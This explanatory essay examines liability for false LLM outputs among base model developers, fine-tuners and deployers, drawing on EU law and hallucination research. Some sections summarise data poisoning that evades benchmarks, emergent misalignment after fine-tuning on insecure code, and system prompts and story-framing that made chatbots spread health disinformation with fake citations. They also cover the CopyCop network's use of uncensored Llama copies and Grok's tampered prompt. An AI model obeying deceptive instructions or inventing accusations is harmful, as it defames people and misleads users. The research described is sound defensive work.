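# Who answers for false outputs: base model developers, fine-tuners and deployers

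## From base model to user: the parties and what it means to answer for a falsehood

Large language models generate text by following patterns in their training data, and some of that text is untrue. An untrue statement can lead to someone losing a job or their reputation. Working out who must answer for it is hard because one company seldom makes the whole product. One firm, the base model developer, trains a general model (the base model) on broad data for others to adapt or build into products. A second firm, the fine-tuner, may train the model further on new data, and a third, the deployer, runs the result in a service that reaches the public. When that service puts out a harmful falsehood, the victim faces several companies, each with some reason to blame the others.

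### The chain, step by step

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that governments set up after a 2023 summit in Britain, describes the chain, starting with data. Developers gather text from across the internet, filter it, and train the model on it. This first stage of training, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which largely explains why so many firms start from somebody else's model.

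OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours of chip time and trillions of tokens (word fragments). The model's knowledge stops at June 2024, so it has to get later information some other way. The developer chooses the sources, filters and tests at this stage, and nobody later in the chain can redo those choices. Even the developer knows the data only roughly, since no one reads trillions of tokens. Developers also do much further training before release; OpenAI, for instance, trained gpt-oss to refuse certain requests and to use tools such as a web browser. The "base model" in a dispute will therefore usually be one that its developer has already trained in ways like these.

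The next party is the fine-tuner, who changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output (gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion of them). *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. It also counts over 900,000 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, and many of these seem to be altered versions of existing models. A fine-tuner knows its own data and can test its own result, but it often knows little about how the original developer built the model, so it may damage a safeguard without noticing.

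The deployer can steer the model without changing its weights. It writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that might give the chatbot a name, a tone and a list of subjects to avoid. It can also change settings such as the "temperature", which makes the output more or less random. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to give system instructions the highest priority, followed by those from the developer, then the user, with text from tools last. A deployer's instructions should therefore override a user's when they conflict. This ranking does not help the model check whether a web page returned by the browsing tool is accurate.

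Many products use document retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input along with the user's question. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a study of EU law, Hacker and Holweg (2026) imagine a maintenance assistant that puts workers in danger because it draws on outdated manuals. They attribute the fault to the choice of database and add that the usual tests could miss it, because such tests often check whether the answer matches the database, and here it does. Whoever keeps the documents can correct them, but the base model developer normally doesn't know they exist.

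The final stage is the product. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. The deployer decides which filters to add and whether to offer a button for complaints. The user usually sees only the reply and can change only the question, though a determined user can word the question to get a falsehood from the model and then publish it.

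One firm can hold several of these roles. OpenAI trains models, runs ChatGPT and hosts a store for versions that other people have customised. The lines between the roles are also blurry, which *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) treats as a reason that responsibility is harder to divide for general-purpose AI than for a system with one narrow task.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a chain that nobody fully controls. The developer knows the model's limitations and common failures but not its eventual uses, while deployers, often smaller and less expert, customise it for the settings where people get hurt. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds the same split among the parties that the EU's AI Act regulates, and concludes that the firm at the top of the chain cannot manage all the risk itself, because some risks appear only once a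 model is running with particular tools in a particular place. This is a fair excuse for a developer who could not have foreseen a use, but a poor one for a developer who knew of a weakness and did not disclose it.

### API access and open weights

How much the developer can still do after release depends on how it releases the model. Bengio and colleagues describe seven options, ranging from models that no outsider can access to models whose weights, data and code are all free to download. Two of these options matter most for false outputs.

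Under API access, the model stays on the developer's servers and customers reach it over the network, so the developer can log requests, refuse them or cut a customer off. According to OpenAI's *your data*, a page of documentation for its API customers, the company by default keeps usage logs for up to 30 days to enforce its usage policies, and these logs may include prompts and responses. Some customers are approved for "zero data retention", which keeps their content out of those logs, and OpenAI then makes them responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its policies. It makes sense for the party that can see the traffic to police it, but this arrangement also means that the developer could have checked the outputs of some API customers and not others.

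With an open-weight model, by contrast, anyone can download the weights, run them and alter them. One such model, gpt-oss-120b, fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI acknowledges that after releasing such a model, it cannot add protections or revoke access if someone fine-tunes it for harm. Bengio and colleagues point out that hosting sites can take down their own copies but not the ones people have already saved. A developer who fixes a flaw cannot make users adopt the fix. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies such a model to cause harm.

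When a developer releases a model's weights, control passes to the fine-tuners and deployers who use them. Williams and colleagues observe that a fine-tuner who holds the weights may be better placed to find and reduce the risks of its own changes than one who works through an API. A developer who can no longer intervene has a stronger case against being held responsible for what happens later. Its case is arguably weaker for the model as released, since it knew it could not correct the model afterwards.

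### Error and deliberate falsehood

A false output can be an error, which researchers often call a hallucination, or it can be intended. Errors have many sources, such as a wrong document, thin data about a person with a common name, or an accidental association in the training text. Nobody chose to make the false statement in these cases, so any blame must be for something a party failed to do, such as filter the data, test the model, or act on a complaint.

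Deliberate falsehood starts with a person, such as a fine-tuner who trains a model on invented stories or a deployer who writes a system prompt telling the model to deceive. Hacker and Holweg give the latter as an example of a prompt serious enough to change a firm's legal position. Such a prompt needs no training and leaves no trace in the weights. An API developer might find it in the logs, but the developer of an open-weight model would never see it. In these cases the main wrongdoer is easy to name, at least in principle, and the argument is over whether anyone else should have stopped them.

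You can't tell from the output's wording which kind it is. Some cases also fall in between. In one that Hacker and Holweg consider, somebody fine-tunes a chatbot on a small set of fringe material, and it then produces conspiracy theories more reliably. Whether that is an accident depends on what the fine-tuner knew and intended, and the evidence for that is in the fine-tuner's files.

### The A-B-C case

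Hacker and Holweg open their study with a hypothetical in which a fine-tuned model wrongly accuses someone, such as a law professor, of criminal misconduct. The fine-tuning data happened to contain several news reports of similar accusations within the same organisation, so the model learned to associate the organisation with the crime and applied that association to the wrong person.

The case can be adapted to three firms. Firm A publishes the weights of a base model with a usage policy. Firm B downloads them and fine-tunes the model on a news archive that includes several reports of fraud at one organisation. Firm C runs B's version as a public chatbot under its own name. A user asks about a man who works at that organisation, and the chatbot replies that a court convicted him of fraud, though no court has. Nobody at A, B or C wanted this, and A has never heard of B or C.

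A similar case occurred in 2024, when the German journalist Martin Bernklau typed his name and town into Microsoft's Copilot. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) recounts that the answers described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman. He had spent years reporting on trials for such crimes. heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* points out that judges and lawyers could have the same problem, since their names also appear beside other people's offences. Bernklau knew which company to complain to, whereas the man in the A-B-C case sees C's name and has no way of knowing about B's archive.

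To find out who caused the statement, Hacker and Holweg propose asking the original and modified models the same questions. If the original doesn't produce the accusation at a statistically significant rate, the modification must be the cause, and only the firm that modified the model should pay. If both models contribute, both firms may be liable. They therefore conclude that A is not liable, provided that it no longer controlled the modified model and had instructed its users properly.

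The test is good where it works, and open weights help because anyone can keep a copy of the original. With API access, the developer may withdraw the old version, so Hacker and Holweg want a voluntary repository of unmodified models. But the test can still mislead. Suppose A's model readily invents convictions for people it has little data on, and B's archive only supplied a name. A comparison that looks only for this man's name would clear A, but one that looks for invented convictions in general might not. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) adds a supplier of training data to the chain and concludes that each party's share of the causation is hard to prove under existing doctrine.

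### Four senses of answering

People who ask which firm "answers" for the statement may have any of four things in mind.

The man probably wants compensation, meaning that a court orders one or more of the firms to pay him for the harm. If several are responsible, joint and several liability may apply, which lets him recover the whole sum from any one of them and leaves them to settle their shares afterwards. This matters a lot when a victim can find C but not B.

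A regulator enforces duties that a firm owes to the public, such as documenting or testing a model. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, national market surveillance authorities enforce most of the EU's AI Act, while the European Commission's AI Office enforces the chapter on general-purpose models. Providers of those models risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The man may complain to a market surveillance authority, but a fine doesn't compensate him.

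C is a deployer in the ordinary sense of running a model for the public, but the EU AI Act defines the term differently. Under *Article 3*, a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. That includes a bank whose staff use a chatbot bought from another company. A company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name is a provider. C may well be both a provider of its chatbot and a deployer in the Act's sense. Collections of AI incidents use yet other definitions, so *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 such incidents, instructs its coders to ignore the databases' own "deployer" field.

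The third sense of answering for a falsehood is contractual. A's usage policy may forbid defamatory uses, and B may have promised C a model fit for the job. If B breaks either commitment, the firm it made that commitment to can complain, but the man normally can't, because nobody promised him anything. For the same reason, a clause in which B accepts all the risk doesn't stop the man from suing A, though it can decide which firm bears the cost in the end.

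Immunity, by contrast, bars a claim against an intermediary for content that someone else supplied. It may be partial. In a 2013 German case about defamatory search suggestions, which Hacker and Holweg discuss, Google's duty to act began when it learned of the problem. An immunity also covers only what its terms specify, so a firm protected from a damages claim may still owe duties to a regulator or a customer. The first difficulty with generated text is whether someone else supplied it at all.

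A firm can therefore be answerable in one sense but not the others. B might break a documentation duty without hurting anybody. C might meet every duty under the AI Act and still lose in court because, as Hacker and Holweg stress, the general duty of care applies whether or not a firm counts as a provider or its system as high-risk. Small companies get lighter treatment from the regulator but, broadly, not under the law of damages. The senses can overlap, though. Several European countries let a victim claim damages when a firm breaks a statute that protects individuals, and Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act is such a statute. If courts agree, the man could rely in his lawsuit on B's breach of a duty to the regulator.

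## Experiments on where falsehoods enter a model

If the man in the A-B-C case sues, each firm will want to show that the false conviction came from another firm's stage. Researchers have studied the stages one at a time, usually by changing one thing, such as the training data or the instructions, and counting the errors that follow. Most of these experiments use trivia or medical questions, and few involve accusations against named people, so applying them to the A-B-C case takes some inference.

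### Pre-training

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts. The researchers argue that pre-training would lead to errors like this even if every sentence in the training text were true.

The argument compares writing with judging. Imagine a quiz made of short statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random errors, where the task is to say which are valid. A language model can take this quiz as it stands, because it assigns a probability to every statement. One counts its answer as "valid" whenever that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem then ties the model's own error rate to its quiz result:

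err ≥ 2 × err_quiz − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_quiz is the share of quiz items it gets wrong, and |V| is the number of valid statements. For birthdays the middle term is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is roughly how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the text. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score by rescaling its probabilities. So a well-trained model that can't distinguish true statements from false ones on some subject will generate falsehoods about it.

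The theorem also gives a way to estimate how many errors to expect. It uses Alan Turing's method of estimating how much a sample has missed from the share of items that appear in it exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, one should expect a freshly pre-trained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The model will probably get Einstein's birthday right, but it may miss one that appears only in an obituary. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by two of the same researchers, proved an earlier bound of this kind, which did not cover prompts or the option of answering "I don't know".

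Criminal records differ somewhat from birthdays because most people have no convictions, a pattern a model could learn. The theorem therefore doesn't predict that A's model will invent a conviction, but it does suggest that the model will be unreliable on details about people who appear once or never in its training data.

The theorem is not a complete defence for A either. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", meaning models straight out of pre-training. A system that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate. A firm like A normally trains its model further before release, and can teach it to abstain then.

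They argue that this further training doesn't solve the problem because developers tune models to do well on benchmarks (standard tests), which reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1−t) points for a mistake. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model that is 60% sure would expect to lose 3 points by guessing and should abstain.

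Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in how people think about unavoidable error. That doesn't affect the proof, and the part about benchmarks is unflattering to developers. But that part is based on an argument about incentives and a short survey, and the researchers didn't retrain a model under the new scoring to test its effect.

Real training text also contains falsehoods, and some people may plant them. Alber and colleagues tested the effect in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, which the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* summarises. They made medical misinformation 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same.

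The rise is modest and appeared under prompts meant to provoke it. The unchanged benchmark scores matter more, because A could run the usual tests, pass them and release a poisoned model in good faith. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of risks in health systems, calls it impractical for experts to screen such large datasets. It also warns that users may mistake a fault planted in training for an attack on the running system, in which case the investigation would start with the wrong firm.

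Benchmarks can also miss poisoning that happens during fine-tuning. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about the same on benchmarks whether researchers fine-tuned it on poisoned or clean medical data. A good score therefore doesn't rule out fault by A or B. In both cases, the main wrongdoer may be an outsider who put false text where a developer would collect it.

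### Fine-tuning on new facts

Later work builds on an experiment by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They first tested which facts PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, already had. For each question they wrote ten prompts with different worked examples, and for each prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and sixteen randomly sampled answers. They labelled a fact unknown if the right answer never appeared, which happened for 36% of the questions. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

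The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on new questions usually peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Accuracy then fell nearly linearly as the model learned the unknown facts. By a fitted equation, learning a training set of only known facts raises test accuracy by about 7 points, while learning one of only unknown facts lowers it by about 8. The model also got worse at questions it had previously answered correctly every time. After training on unknown facts alone, it got 95.6% of these right if training stopped early and 55.8% after all fifty passes.

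Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same effect in two families of open-weight models newer than PaLM 2-S, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They trained on 8,000 facts the model had and 8,000 it lacked, then tested it on other facts it had reliably got right before. Accuracy on these peaked at 93%, then dropped by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When they trained only on familiar facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the drop came from the new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

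They also looked for the reason by teaching the model facts about invented places, such as that Bergadena is in Greece. Some places had plausible names (Bergadena combines Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes for names. The model learned both sets perfectly. With a million new facts, the plausible names lowered accuracy on real cities such as Milan by 39 points, while the codes lowered it by 4 at most.

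Their mathematical account treats the model as a memory that pairs subjects with answers. A training step on a new fact changes an old fact's score by the product of the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), a term for the new answer, and the overlap between the model's internal representations of the two subjects. When the overlap is close to zero, the old fact mostly survives, however many new facts are added. The account predicts which old facts are damaged more, but not by how much.

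B's news archive would be full of unfamiliar people with ordinary names, which looks close to the worst case in these experiments. If the analogy holds, B could make the model wrong about people who aren't in the archive at all. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that after a model learns new facts, the answers from those facts become more probable even in unrelated contexts. In the A-B-C case, this would mean "convicted of fraud" appearing beside the wrong name.

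The nearest thing to a direct test is in *Stick to What You Know*, by Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, on the same prompts each time and varied only the share of factual claims in the training answers that the original model could recall. They then asked the fine-tuned models for short biographies of 500 people. When the original model could recall all the claims in the training answers, the person's Wikipedia page supported 51.8% of the claims in the resulting biographies. The figure was 39.5% when the original model could recall half of them and 39.1% when it could recall none.

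However, the model trained only on familiar claims refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies, compared with 13 and 4 for the others, and it produced fewer supported claims in total. A refusal would have been ideal for the man in the A-B-C case, but C's customers may not want a chatbot that declines two questions in five. Nearly half of what the model did write still had no support. The controlled test also covers only one small model and one dataset, and other models did the fact-checking.

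### Narrow training with broad effects

The experiments above used training data that contained facts. In 2025, Betley and colleagues instead fine-tuned GPT-4o only on computer code with security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including some that expressed a willingness to hurt people. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It suggests that a fine-tuner who only wanted a coding assistant could end up with a model that also misleads people about other things.

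Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, ran a much larger version of Betley and colleagues' experiment. They point out that the original headline rate of 20% came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because they gave interesting results, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They trained one copy each of GPT-4o and twelve open-weight models on insecure code, and another copy of each on secure code as a control. The original effect reappeared in GPT-4o, and its insecure copy scored 19.5 percentage points below its control on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

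Only two of the twelve open models showed the broader misalignment in both training runs, and both had over 200 billion parameters. Three more showed it in only one run, although the runs differed only in their random starting point. Loss of truthfulness was more common, appearing in 13 combinations of model and run, compared with 7 for the broader misalignment. After training on reckless medical advice instead of code, 7 of 12 models became less truthful on TruthfulQA.

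Other work casts doubt on how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also induced misalignment, but found it "considerably more brittle" than earlier work implied. A few well-behaved examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but that result depended largely on the length of the responses in the data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which applied one procedure to eight open-weight models with thirteen datasets, reports that measured rates depend on the model that judges the answers and on the scoring cut-off. It can also be hard to tell misbehaviour from a general loss of ability caused by fine-tuning. That distinction hardly matters to a victim of a false statement, since both lead to untrue answers.

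Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that internal signals in a model before narrow fine-tuning could predict its scores on particular questions afterwards. If so, some of the behaviour that seems to come from B's training was already latent in the model A released. The evidence so far shows that narrow fine-tuning can make a model less truthful on unrelated subjects, but not that it usually does. B could not have known without testing whether its own model would be affected.

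### Deployment

A system prompt alone can be enough to make a model produce falsehoods. In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2025), Modi, Menz and colleagues tested this on five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok Beta, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2-90B Vision and Gemini 1.5 Pro. According to The ASCO Post's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Are Vulnerable to Spreading Malicious False Health Information*, the team accessed the models through their APIs, gave them system-level instructions to answer health queries incorrectly, and used ten health questions.

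RT Magazine's *AI Chatbot Safeguards Fail to Stop Health Disinformation* reports that the resulting chatbots consistently produced disinformation. The publicly available chatbots the team examined in OpenAI's GPT Store did so at a rate of 97%. Cyprus Mail's *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (2025) adds that the answers came with fake citations to real medical journals. In a statement from the University of South Australia (2025), the researchers called current protections "inconsistent and insufficient".

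Those instructions are clearly the cause here, because the same models are ordinary assistants without them. It is less clear how much the developer could have stopped. The closest thing to a repeat of the experiment suggests that this varies a lot between firms. In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Modi, Alex and colleagues tried 90 prompts across six consumer chatbots in late November 2025. ChatGPT and Claude produced no disinformation. Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini were substantially vulnerable, particularly when the request was disguised, for example as a story.

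That study tested finished consumer products, which include the companies' own instructions and filters. A deployer with API access writes its own system prompt, so the good results for ChatGPT and Claude don't carry over to its product. It is unclear whether a system prompt alone would still make the models of late 2026 produce falsehoods.

A deployer can also spread falsehoods by accident, through the text it gives the model. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that tested nine leading models with more than a million prompts. The models would repeat false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes or social-media discussions.

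### Running the same question on both models

Hacker and Holweg's test for who caused a false statement puts the same questions to the original model and the modified one, as many of these experiments do. A careful version would also vary the prompt and sample repeatedly, as Gekhman and colleagues do. If the tester collects 160 answers from each model, and B's version calls the man a fraudster in 100 of them while A's never does, B's training is the cause on any sensible reading. The tester can then run B's model with and without C's system prompt, and with and without C's documents, to see whether C contributed.

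Open weights allow a finer measurement. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used pairs of fixed answers, one bad and one good, to calculate how fine-tuning changed the probability of the bad answer relative to the good one. In each of three fine-tuned versions, the relative probability had shifted towards the bad answer in nine of ten validation pairs. Researchers could apply the same method to "he was convicted of fraud" and its denial, without waiting for the model to produce the accusation. The result would show that B's fine-tuning made the accusation more likely, though perhaps still very unlikely.

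The test is weaker when the falsehood is rare. If A's model makes no accusation in 160 answers, its true rate could still be nearly 2%, since the usual 95% upper limit is about three divided by the number of trials. At 2%, a chatbot that gets the question a thousand times would accuse the man about twenty times. To rule this out, a court would need thousands of samples and would have to know the temperature and prompt C was using.

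Falsehoods about obscure people are harder to trace, because the model may invent something different each time, as with Kalai's birthday. Comparing repeated answers to the same question helps a little. In *LAAF*, a review of research on accountability for language models, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) describe ten answers that fall into groups of seven, two and one by meaning, and treat this spread as a sign of hallucination. Ten answers that all describe the same fraud conviction would probably point to a specific source in the training data, the prompt or the documents. But Chaturvedi and colleagues note that this check can't catch errors that a model makes confidently and consistently, so agreement among the answers is no evidence that they are true.

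Sometimes there is no original model to compare with. Becker and colleagues could follow OLMo 3, an open model, through its developer's training because the intermediate versions are public. The share of supported claims in its biographies rose from 30.7% after the first round of fine-tuning to 51.8% after the last, while refusals rose from 9 to 229. They could not do this for Qwen 3, whose intermediate versions are unavailable. The result also depends on which version counts as "the original", since B's model might look better than one of A's versions and worse than another. Chaturvedi and colleagues observe that providers update weights, safety layers and system prompts after release while deployers change their document collections, so the system that made the statement may no longer exist by the time anyone investigates.

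A deeper problem, which more samples won't fix, is that the comparison holds A's model constant and varies B's training, so any change will seem to come from B. Schreiber and Goldstein instead held the fine-tuning data constant and varied the base model, and the same insecure code consistently damaged some models and left others alone. That design makes the choice of base model look like the cause. Both readings are correct because the harm needed both ingredients, and the experiment can't settle how to divide responsibility between them. For the same reason, tracing a falsehood to B's training doesn't prove that B was careless. B's archive might be entirely accurate and still lead the model to say false things about other people.

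### What each firm could have prevented

A could not have removed all error from pre-training. It could have trained the model to say "I don't know" more often, and penalized wrong answers when testing it on questions about obscure people. Now that A has released the weights, its only defense against a hostile system prompt is the resistance it trained into them. Williams and colleagues also doubt that upstream developers could predict or mitigate the risks of every possible modification. A can easily keep its old versions and tell fine-tuners about known weaknesses. Schreiber and Goldstein add that firms offering fine-tuning through an API should let customers inspect intermediate versions, which OpenAI's service did not.

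B, the fine-tuner, had the most options for preventing the accusation, at least if it came from B's training. The easiest was to stop training sooner. In Schreiber and Goldstein's code experiments, early stopping avoided the loss of truthfulness in 11 of 13 cases, while the models kept 99% of the skill on average. For GPT-4o, where they couldn't inspect intermediate versions, a much lower learning rate removed about three quarters of the general misalignment. But B would have to measure truthfulness separately, because only 5 of the 15 affected cases showed both untruthfulness and broader misalignment.

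New facts need a different remedy. Kaplan and colleagues cut the loss of old knowledge from about 15 points to 2 by penalising the model for drifting from its own earlier answers, and it still learned nearly all the new facts. If B didn't need the model to learn new facts, it could have updated only the attention layers, which left the old knowledge almost intact. If B wanted the chatbot to answer questions about the news, Becker and colleagues think document retrieval or continued pre-training suits new knowledge better than fine-tuning. These methods are recent and come from experiments on fairly small models, so it would be harsh to blame a small firm for not using them in 2024, though that excuse gets weaker each year.

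C can't inspect the weights and probably doesn't know about B's archive, but it controls the instructions. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation* reports that a simple warning in the prompt meaningfully reduced the repetition of false medical details. C can also check answers before users see them. Alber and colleagues' filter compares a model's medical statements with a database of known biomedical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful statements, and 81.3% of the statements it flagged were harmful. No such database exists for the criminal records of private individuals, so C might do better to block questions about whether a named person has committed a crime. C is also the only firm certain to have seen the statement go out, and unless it logs the prompt, the documents and the model version, nobody will be able to run the comparison afterwards.

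## Modified models in use and the enforcement of usage policies

Unlike researchers who compare models in a laboratory, outsiders who notice a model spreading falsehoods in public usually don't know what was changed, and have to work it out from what its operators left behind or disclosed. They had to do this in 2025 with a Russian propaganda network that seems to have run altered copies of Meta's Llama, and with xAI's chatbot Grok after somebody rewrote its instructions. Google's Gemma also caused a scandal that year, but there was no sign that anyone had altered it.

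### CopyCop's fake news sites

CopyCop is a covert Russian network that runs fake news sites. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the research team at the security company Recorded Future counts over 300 sites the network set up that year. They posed as local newspapers, political parties and fact-checkers in countries such as the United States, France and Canada. The team thinks John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from a Moscow think tank and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

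The chain behind these sites looks much like the A-B-C case. Meta trained Llama 3 and published the weights. Others then made "uncensored" versions, which refuse far fewer requests, and posted them on Hugging Face. Recorded Future believes CopyCop runs one of these on its own servers, which the GRU reportedly helped pay for. Dougan may have fine-tuned the model further, since he said at a Moscow meeting in January 2025 that he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to use in fine-tuning Western models.

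The evidence that CopyCop ran its own copy of an altered Llama model is circumstantial but decent. One site published an article that still contained model output giving a knowledge cut-off of January 2023, close to the March 2023 cut-off of the Llama model the team suspects. In a television interview, Dougan showed a script that called Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. The exact version is a guess. The team narrowed the choice to two mainly because they were the most popular uncensored versions.

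The model seems to have done the routine work of rewriting real news stories in bulk, which made the sites look like functioning newspapers. People appear to have prepared the most damaging falsehoods, such as a forged letter on Ukrainian presidential paper and deepfake videos of supposed victims. Of the 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own invented stories or attracted mentions on social media. Meta's model therefore contributed more to the sites' credibility than to any particular lie, and a person named in one of the forgeries would have a weak case against Meta.

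As far as the report shows, nobody in this chain has been held accountable to the victims. Meta couldn't disable a copy of its model on somebody else's server. The US Treasury has linked Dougan to the think tank and the GRU, and the report recommends continuing to expose such networks. The team thinks uncensoring the model made it worse at following instructions, which would explain the stray sentences that gave the sites away.

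### Grok's system prompt

In May 2025 Grok, which answers users on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked about a baseball player's salary and got an explanation of the supposed genocide. Grok stopped doing this within a few hours, and many of the replies were deleted.

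xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day and then published an explanation. According to the statement, which Gizmodo quotes, someone made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) adds that, by xAI's account, the change had bypassed the company's review process. The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized prompt change for an incident in February. Grok had questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll as well, and xAI had not clarified whether the May change was responsible.

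The explanation is plausible, since experiments with health questions had already shown that a system prompt alone can make an ordinary assistant give false answers. But the only evidence for the explanation came from xAI. Asking the chatbot didn't help either. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that when CNBC asked whether someone had programmed Grok to promote the idea, the reply was no.

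xAI trained the model, wrote its instructions and ran the service, so it had no other company to blame, only an unnamed person who had got around its rules. That may matter inside the company, but an outsider harmed by the posts could fairly answer that controlling who edits the prompt was xAI's job. In a different case, a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop Grok from spreading a false claim about a campaign group.

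xAI promised extra checks on prompt changes and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The second measure is useful, because anyone can now compare the wording before and after an incident. Outsiders still have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use, and xAI hasn't earned much trust by its openness. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored thirteen AI companies on how much they disclose, and xAI came joint last with 14 points out of 100.

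### Gemma after Senator Blackburn's complaint

Gemma is a family of open-weight models from Google. In autumn 2025 US Senator Marsha Blackburn found that a Gemma model answered the question "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" with false allegations and links to fake news articles. She wrote to Google's chief executive, having already questioned a Google representative in a Senate hearing about similar fabrications concerning Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who has sued Google.

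Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website where developers try out models. Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reports that Google says it never meant Gemma for factual questions from consumers, and adds that developers could still use the model through the API. Existing copies of the weights also kept working.

Senator Marsha Blackburn emphasized this in a second letter. Her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025) quotes her argument that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications, and that Google's withdrawal did nothing to stop these. She is right, because Google had closed only the one place where it was both base model developer and deployer, and everyone else's copies of Gemma kept working as before.

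She also argued that the falsehoods were avoidable, because Google's flagship Gemini did not invent allegations when given the same question. This shows that Google can build a product that handles the question better, but not that it could put the same protection into the weights of a smaller model. A consumer product can also rely on web search and filters, which aren't included when someone downloads a model. One question to each model is also weak evidence, and the comparison can't establish the letter's further accusation that Google is politically biased.

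Her objection to Google's distinction between "consumer products" and "developer models" is stronger. She called it an admission that Google had knowingly released a model without safeguards it knew how to build. A developer that expects its model to make false claims about people can warn the firms that build on it, but the warning does not protect the people those claims are about.

### What the policies forbid

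Developers try to control what happens after release mainly through usage policies. Customers must accept the policy to use the model, and the developer can withdraw access if they break it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers people who use its apps, businesses on its API, customers who come through cloud providers and authorised resellers, and the end users of other companies' products that contain its model, Claude. If C builds its chatbot on Claude, the policy therefore applies, on paper, to members of the public who use the chatbot.

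Usage policies differ in how they prohibit falsehoods. OpenAI's *Usage policies*, effective from 29 October 2025, prohibit customers from using its services for defamation, threats, intimidation or harassment. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* states that the company also prohibits election interference and deception about whether content was generated by AI. An earlier Anthropic policy, under a heading on misinformation, barred customers from creating and disseminating "deceptive or misleading information about a group, entity or person".

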